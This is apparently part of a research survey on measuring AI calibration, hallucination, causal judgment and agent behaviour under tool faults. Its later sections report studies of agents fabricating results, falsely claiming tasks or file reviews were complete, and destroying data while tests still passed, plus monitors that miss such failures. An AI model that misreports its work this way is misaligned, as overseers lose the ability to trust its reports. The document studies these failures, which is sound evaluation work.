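Evaluators who test models on X-rays or satellite images know what data the models were trained on. Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so an evaluator can't easily tell whether a question about an obscure disease is new to the model or appeared in that data with its answer. A model that has memorised a test can look well calibrated on it and still make confident errors on other questions.

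Kumar and colleagues checked for this by asking 12 models to list the variables in six published causal diagrams, given only a description and a reference to the source. They examined a model further if it listed nearly the right number of variables and more than 85% of the correct ones. This flagged five of the 72 combinations of model and diagram, all involving one diagram with seven variables. The check can reveal a memorised diagram, but a model it doesn't flag may still have read the same medical facts in a textbook.

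Keeping questions private is another precaution. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on its public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by only 0.2 points on average, so models don't seem to have gained from seeing the public questions. But a private question can ask about a widely published fact. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the questions come from outside the training data, and it is safer to describe them as difficult than as examples of distribution shift.

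### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The new version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Models answer each question once, in their own words. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because of the question changes alone, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

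The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so the number of wrong answers a user sees also depends on accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy. Fable 5.2 had the top three results, scoring 79%, 78% and 77% at its three highest effort settings, so every other model scored 77% or below. These figures put limits on the share of all questions that each model got wrong.

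| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | At most 77% | At least 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% | 79% | About 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | At most 77% | At least 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | At most 77% | At most 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | At most 77% | At most 4% |
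| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | At most 77% | At most 4% |

Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it must have got about 12% wrong. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right, but because of rounding, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Fable 5.2 therefore answers the most questions correctly, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest instead of declining. Astra's hallucination rate is about 15 times Argon's, and its share of wrong answers across all questions is at least three times as high. A user who doesn't check the answers would see fewer false statements from Argon, but possibly many more refusals.

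The test can't show how many of those refusals were unnecessary, because nobody sees the answers the models withheld. A low rate is also not a sign of knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%.

Carbon's rate also rises with effort, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. Carbon probably gave more wrong answers at high effort. Turning refusals into right answers would also raise the rate, by shrinking the denominator. But without any extra wrong answers, the denominator would have to shrink by more than half, which would require accuracy to rise by at least 30 points.

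When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six correct answers for every incorrect one on a harder set of questions.

Other organisations also use the term "hallucination rate" for their own measurements. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in the table, first gave a rate of 4.2%. According to Fortune (2026), the company lowered this to 2% within hours and cut its figure for the previous model from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Comparing either 4.2% or 2% with the 59% in the table would require knowing which questions and denominator OpenAI used.

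### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Models that guess too often might be trained to recognise what they don't know. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what such training teaches. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models gave their predictions before answering and wrote out no reasoning. They were tested on different categories of questions from those used in training.

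In this study, a model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency measures how concentrated its probability is, whichever option it favours:

consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. If it gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. A confidence score based on consistency would be the same in both cases, so it could not be used to detect the error.

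Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation on the test questions was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from a change of method, because the researchers replaced the stated estimate with a number read from the model's internal activity.

The average hides a difference between subjects. The table gives the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested within each subject.

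| Subject | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model was far too confident in many cases where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although its true accuracy on a question was often close to zero.

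Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between training and test questions. The arithmetic test problems lay between easier and harder problems used in training, whereas medical test topics such as ophthalmology were separate subjects. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

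The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to those in training. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to the position of an outside observer who has watched someone answer many questions and knows which topics that person does badly on. This experience is of little use for judging the person's answers on a new topic.

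A model may have learned a false statement from its training text as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues therefore suggest that highly consistent errors may be undetectable from the model alone. Similarly, with the flipped shortcut, nothing in the input distinguished the cases where the shortcut had become wrong.

The study reports correlations, so it does not give the unflagged share at any threshold. It also measures distance only from the questions used in the extra training, and any of the test questions could have been in the models' original training data. Larger models that reason before answering might behave differently.

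### Do other training methods transfer better?

Finlay and colleagues report good results on unfamiliar tasks with their training method, CALIBER. Each response contains a confidence estimate, then the reasoning and answer, then a second confidence estimate. Training rewards the first estimate for matching the model's success rate on that problem, and the second for matching whether this particular answer is right.

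With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p for the second confidence, the rewards for the answer and for the second confidence add up to a constant plus

c − (p − c)²

A right answer at 95% confidence earns 0.9975, and a wrong one loses 0.9025. If the model states confidence p and its chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This reaches its maximum, q², when p equals q. The model therefore gains both by stating its true chance of being right and by becoming more accurate. Without the reward for accuracy, it could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

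Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. On mathematics problems like those in training, CALIBER reduced the smaller model's calibration error to less than half that of the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. On science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), CALIBER had the lowest calibration error and Brier score of the methods compared. On SimpleQA, another test of factual knowledge, it was competitive but not the best.

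Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same formula for a single confidence given after the answer. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. At that accuracy, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 35.8% would have a Brier score of 0.230, so training did more than lower the model's confidence in every answer.

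The share of errors with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Multiplying these shares by the error rates shows that confident errors fell from 58% of all answers to 2.5%. However, the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of how errors were classified, one using the confidence score and the other using a second language model that reads the reasoning and ignores the score. The 2.5% figure holds only if the confidence score was used.

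In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is q, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5q exceeds 7q − 2, which is when q is below about 57%. The rewards set this threshold even though the model never states its confidence as a number.

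Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, so wrong answers without a marker fell from about 51% of all answers to 30%.

These successes conflict less with the findings of Yax and colleagues than they might seem to. Consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, so confidence that tracks only consistency can still improve calibration on a new task. Calibration error can also be low when a model makes many consistent errors, provided it gets enough other answers right at the same confidence. And by reasoning first, a model may find a contradiction or a failed calculation that it could not have known about beforehand.

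The disagreement is over whether training can reveal errors that a model makes every time. One could test this by collecting unfamiliar questions on which a CALIBER-trained model gives the same wrong answer in nearly all attempts. Low second confidence on those questions, which an average over a whole benchmark can't show, would mean that the training taught something the models in the other study did not learn.

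### Scoring answers to causal questions

The right response to a causal question may be to say that the evidence is insufficient and to name what is missing, whereas an evaluator of factual questions needs only the right answer. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of golfers who use a certain brand of ball and score better, but who also have more experience and train harder. Experience is a confounder if it affects both the choice of ball and the score. A good response does not attribute the better scores to the ball, but names the confounder and asks whether anyone compared golfers of similar skill.

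CausalT5k has 5,147 such cases, and T3, which Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, introduces, is a subset of 454. Both benchmarks score three abilities separately:

- Utility is the share of valid causal claims that the model accepts. For example, a claim may rest on a randomised trial.
- Safety is the share of invalid claims that it rejects, such as the claim about golf balls.
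- Wise refusal is justified abstention. In CausalT5k, the model must identify the flaw, ask for the information that would resolve it and decline to endorse the claim until someone supplies it. "More research is needed" earns no credit.

If rejecting a claim counts as flagging it, 100% minus Utility is a false-alarm rate. The simplest test, which has 100 cases, shows that Safety alone is not enough.

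| Model | Utility | Safety | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 68% |

Haiku rejected almost every invalid claim, but it also rejected 60% of the valid ones. With 50 valid claims, its true Utility could be from 26% to 55%. Chang identifies the Sonnet model as version 3.5, while Geng and colleagues give the same figures for version 4.5. All these models are at least a year old, so the results illustrate kinds of failure rather than the behavior of current models.

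#### Hedging

The hardest questions are about what would have happened if history had gone differently. One is whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The possible answers are "valid", "invalid" and "conditional". The correct one is "conditional", because the result would also have depended on teammates, coaching and injuries.

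Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time and had a Safety of 20%, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. A "conditional" answer to an invalid claim counts as a failure but is also a warning, so the low score does not mean that GPT-5.2 confidently accepted four-fifths of the invalid claims. If it hedged in 92% of cases, it gave unhedged wrong answers in at most 8%. Its problem was hedging, both on valid claims and on invalid claims it should have rejected.

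Another set of Chang's figures doesn't fit this account. It lists 59.5% of GPT-5.2's answers as correct and only 15% as excessive hedging. But for 92% of the answers to be "conditional", at least 32.5% must have been unjustified hedges, even if every correct answer was "conditional".

#### What a change of answer reveals

On 304 cases, Chang also told models that they were probably wrong and asked them to think again. An evaluator could treat a changed answer as a sign of low confidence, but this would work only if models changed wrong answers more often than right ones.

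| Model | Accuracy before the challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 20.7% |

For GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were the least accurate, this flag would have caught every error with a false-alarm rate of 21%. It would have done worse than chance for Haiku, which abandoned most of its right answers and kept almost all of its wrong ones. The figures are based on only about ten wrong answers for Sonnet and about six for GPT-4 Turbo.

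### Naming a confounder and ignoring it

A model can describe a confounder correctly and still endorse the claim. Geng and colleagues measured this on 1,000 flawed claims.

| Model | Named the flaw | Named it but didn't act on it | Share of named flaws it didn't act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 55.2% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 47.9% | 58% |
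| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 51.0% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 51.1% | 66% |

Every model that named a flaw failed to act on it more than half the time. Whether these errors count as flagged depends on who reads the response. A program that reads only the final verdict would miss the named flaw, so at least 55.2% of Sonnet's responses would be unflagged errors. If a careful reader treats the named flaw as a warning, at most 12.8% would be unflagged errors, because Sonnet named the flaw in all the others.

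Some of these models did much better on another 1,360 cases from the same benchmark, which contain tempting but invalid claims. Sonnet accepted 1.5% of those claims and GPT-3.5 accepted 17.3%. Stricter scoring on the first test could explain part of the gap, since that test draws on the requirements for a wise refusal, but Geng and colleagues don't compare the two sets directly. Very low rates on the second test are also hard to interpret because reviewers judged only 94% of the benchmark's cases structurally correct.

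Chang proposes a remedy for responses whose verdict contradicts their reasoning. A second model, which isn't given the correct answer, checks whether the verdict follows from the written reasoning and sends the response back if it doesn't. GPT-5.2 hedged less under this procedure. The procedure also changes the instructions and asks for more structured answers, and Chang did not test which part reduced the hedging. The check can catch a confounder that is mentioned in the reasoning but ignored in the verdict, but not one missing from the reasoning, because a response passes if its reasoning is wrong but consistent with its verdict.

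### False causal links at high confidence

Before analysing any data, researchers also use language models to suggest which variables cause which. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 12 open models and six published causal diagrams, on subjects including medicine, ecology and industry. For each ordered pair of variables, they asked the models whether the first directly causes the second and requested a confidence from 0 to 100.

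In a chain where exposure to a virus leads to infection and infection leads to a positive test, exposure affects the test only indirectly. If the published diagrams are correct, the models wrongly reported a direct link for 40.0% of such indirect pairs, 36.0% of pairs whose true link runs the other way, and 28.2% of all other unlinked pairs.

The models stated a confidence of at least 80% for 80.8% of their false links between indirect pairs and 84.6% of those between reversed pairs. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives confident false links for about 32% of all indirect pairs and 30% of all reversed pairs. These calculations don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show whether an 80% threshold would separate false links from true ones. They also don't isolate confounding, because pairs that share only a common cause are counted among the other unlinked pairs.

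Word probabilities were no better, as they were often close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement among prompts or models was better calibrated on average and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the advantage was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Larger models did better on five of the six diagrams. On the largest diagram, which has 186 variables, model size made no difference, and only about 2% of the links that the models reported were real. That diagram has so many pairs of variables and so few true links that even a modest rate of false links produces far more false links than real ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the links that models suggest as weak prior evidence and check them against other sources.

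### Abstention by agents that analyse data

Leban and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, test agents that can run their own analysis instead of relying only on variable names. They generate the causal problems from scratch, which greatly reduces the risk that an agent remembers the answer. For each problem, they draw a random causal model, simulate data from it and have a language model turn the variables into a story, for example about farm subsidies and soil erosion. The agent sees the story and the data but not the causal model. In some versions, noisy stand-ins replace key variables.

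Some questions are about an effect that the data can't determine, for example because of a hidden confounder, and the agent should then abstain. Leban and Sun know the causal model, so they can score both unjustified answers and unjustified abstentions. Unlike in CIVeX, the agent has to work out for itself whether the data can determine the effect.

The AI Accelerator Institute reports results for six agents on 100 stories. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both passed 82.4% of tasks, but on the benchmark's main score, where lower is better, Claude came first with 0.278 and GPT-5.5 came fifth with 0.561. Gemma 4 26B submitted a valid response to every task and came last. The institute suggests that Gemma answered when it should have abstained. The overall results can't confirm this, since an agent could also come last by giving poor answers to questions that the data can answer. Distinguishing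 between these explanations would require each agent's separate abstention rates on answerable and unanswerable questions.

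## Agents whose tools fail with or without an error message

An agent does a task by calling tools such as databases, file systems and web services, and any of these calls can fail. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's revenue, and the database returns only half of the rows. The agent could point out that the data look incomplete, run the query again, or report the total of half the rows as the answer. It may never state a confidence, so an evaluator has to judge from what it says and does whether it flagged the problem.

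The evaluator can check whether the agent flags the fault right after it happens or in the final report, and the two checks can give different results. An agent may notice a problem halfway through and still finish with a confident wrong answer, or miss the problem at first and learn of it later from a failed test.

### Error rates for whole tasks

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers of four agents in 2,100 runs with a faulty tool. They counted an answer as a fabrication if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent said it had no result or gave none. Fabrications are therefore unflagged errors, and their share of all runs is the confident-error rate.

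| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Accepted-error rate | Unflagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 49% | 63% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 20% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 70% | 16% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 28% | 32% |

The last two columns assume that no correct answer came with a warning. When the system denied permission, agents flagged 84% of their errors. But they rarely found the answer another way, so 70% of the results they presented as fact were fabrications. Partial data caused far more fabrications, but results presented as fact were more likely to be correct than when permission was denied.

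Agents with similar accuracy can also differ widely in the share of their errors that go unflagged. DeepSeek-V4 got 67.6% of runs right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 62.9%, but 17% of DeepSeek's errors were unflagged, compared with 51% of Haiku's.

### Placing a fault on purpose

Records of everyday failures are weak evidence of how a faulty tool affects an agent, because task difficulty is a confounder. Harder tasks take more tool calls and so run into more faults, but agents also fail them more often for other reasons. Fault injection removes this confounder by placing a fault of a known type at a known step and comparing the result with runs of the same task without the fault.

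Agents behave differently from run to run, so one fault-free run is not a reliable reference. In Kraishan (2026), *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same model and task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a corrupted value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. The measure covers only what agents did to files and accounts, so it would miss a wrong number that an agent only reported to the user.

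*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces the variation by recording every tool response in a clean run and replaying the responses with exactly one changed. It uses the live tools only when the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording.

Some injected faults never take effect. Two of Kraishan's faults targeted a particular tool, and the agent called that tool in only 71% and 74% of trials. Kraishan excluded the other trials, so the results cover only those where the agent's choices led it to the fault. Kaynar and colleagues kept all their runs. This preserves the comparison but dilutes the measured effect, because in 101 of their 324 partial-data runs the fault either never fired or changed nothing.

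### Visible errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel, managing files and trading shares. Three of the four faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format. For example, a number was off by 20% to 60%, or a list was missing an item. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. A language model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

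| Fault | Trials | Treated as a problem | Points above the fault-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 64.8 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 64.4 |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 64.4 |
| Corrupted value | 374 | 58.8% | 32.0 |
| None | 306 | 26.8% | – |

Across the three faults that come with an error message, agents had a detection rate of 91.3%. The three rates are nearly identical, although one fault calls for a retry, another for a new plan and the third for a reworded request. This suggests that agents respond mainly to the error message.

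Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value, but also in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. Some of their reports after a corrupted value were therefore probably false alarms. If false alarms are equally common in all conditions, the corruption itself prompted a report in (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 44% of the corrupted-value trials without a false alarm. The same correction gives 88% for faults with an error message. That is twice the rate for corrupted values, compared with about 1.6 times before the correction.

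The false-alarm rate also limits what an operator can learn when an agent reports a problem. If one call in 100 returned a corrupted value and the others worked, only about 2% of the reports would concern a corrupted value. Some of the other reports might still be useful, for instance if a correct result revealed an obstacle to the task.

Kraishan checked the judge's labels against one author's coding of 92 trials. They agreed on 85.9%, with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A finer scheme, which separated agents that acknowledged an anomaly from those that explained it away, had a kappa of only 0.47, so Kraishan dropped it. Random labelling mistakes would make the gap between visible and silent faults look smaller than it is. But the mistakes would make the gap look larger if the judge detects a reply to an error message more easily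 than a subtle doubt about a number.

Silent faults also seem to be a minority. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classified problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that connect models to tools. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the faults, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays or missing responses 9.7%. If agents missed 41.2% of the content faults and 8.7% of the others, as in Kraishan's trials, content faults would account for about half of all missed faults. The true share of silent faults may be higher, because people can't report faults they don't notice.

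### Reasoning and reminders to check

Kraishan's six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models. The drop was 16.6 points for the Qwen pair, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovery did not differ significantly. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so those calls never ran.

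Kaynar and colleagues found that stopping agents from writing out their reasoning raised fabrications from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. They compared the same model with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models with different training. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan would count an agent as missing a problem if it noticed the problem but didn't report it, even if it then avoided a wrong answer. So written reasoning can help a given model, but a model sold as a reasoning model isn't necessarily better at noticing faults.

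Asking models to be more careful did little about silent faults. Kraishan told one pair of models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrications fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission. They went from 38% to 40% with partial data, which an agent won't report if it mistakes half a table for the whole table.

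### False reports of success

An agent can also falsely claim success when every tool worked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined this on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents end a task by recording "success" or "fail", and a program checks what changed in the apps. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

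The share of failures that agents leave unflagged depends on which failures are counted. Advani studied two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and excluded 1,042 of their runs that stopped without recording a status. If all of those runs failed and a missing status counts as a flag, the unflagged share drops to 49%. The two designs recorded success in 2,014 runs, and 71% of those successes were false. False successes made up 41% of all 3,510 runs. The models tested are old and include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

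In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, without introducing any faults. They asked agents to review a set of files and counted a file as covered if at least one distinctive line from it appeared in the tool results. Even by that standard, 774 of 1,140 reviews (67.9%) left out at least one file.

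In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The unflagged share is 52.8% if only false claims count and 80.4% if silence counts too, as it should here, because a reader would assume that the agent had done what it was asked. Reviews falsely described as complete missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for reviews that covered every file. The rates may be lower in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues designed their five scenarios to be demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

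*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from developers' real work sessions against records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. This figure isn't comparable with the 75.8% because it is a share of all reports, including those on successful work.

### The role of external checks

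An external check may still expose a mistake that an agent overlooks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied mistakes that agents made on their own. When reasoning, coding agents missed the error in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents that operated a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks because they got less useful feedback. Rahman and colleagues call this contrast directional because it rests on smaller samples. The two groups also had different tasks.

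Experiments that change only the agent's surroundings give stronger evidence. Kaynar and colleagues varied what a faulty call returned while keeping the tool, step and models the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made an airline booking tool confirm a change it had not made. Agents relied on the false confirmation in all 115 runs without an interface cue to recheck the reservation, and in 76 of 115 runs with the cue.

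How an agent handles a fault also depends on the model. In the main test with the same booking fault, GPT-5.6-luna looked at the reservation before relying on the confirmation in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. The type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%, though Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more. Larger models are not necessarily safer. Iannillo and colleagues found that a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its fault-free score under faults than one with 20 billion.

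Whether a failure is loud or silent therefore depends on the model, its tools and the checks around them. A silent-failure rate measured with good tests in place may not hold for the same model without them.

Checks do not catch every failure. In AgentCheck, automatic retries raised one agent's successes after timeouts from 3 out of 10 to all 10. They did not help with outdated data, where successes went from 4 to 3, because nothing triggered a retry. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. It cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. A test can also pass when the agent has done damage elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that counted as solved although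 the agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment.

A second language model may be a poor check on whether an agent succeeded. Advani gave five language models the full records of customer-service tasks, and none achieved an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. They tended to label a run successful if it closed with confident language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks. When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

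Yang and colleagues did better by having GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the work records. Its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%, compared with about 80% when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But the correct labels also came from those records, so this test can't show how many false claims the records don't reveal.

### How a corrupted result differs from a confounder

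A corrupted tool result resembles a concept shift, because it changes the relation between what the tool returns and what is true. If the value is plausible and nothing else the agent has seen contradicts it, the input looks normal and the agent has no basis for lowering its confidence, as with the flipped shortcut.

Often, however, the agent can look for evidence that contradicts the tool. In the main booking test, He and colleagues found 101 runs in which an agent relied on the false confirmation. The agent had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the confirmation in 17 of these runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. So the agent disregarded evidence it had in only 17 runs, and failed to look in time in the other 84. But agents can fail even when they have the evidence. When He and colleagues altered a return date, making it impossible given the outbound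 date in the same record, agents relied on it in all 149 runs.

Confounding is harder to detect than corruption by rechecking the data. A corrupted result is false, so one accurate reading from an independent source can refute it. Confounded records can all be accurate, and the agent's mistake is to treat a correlation as a causal effect. Since comparing the records with another copy would only confirm them, the agent needs a measurement of the confounder or an experiment, such as the randomised trials available in Causal-ToolBench.
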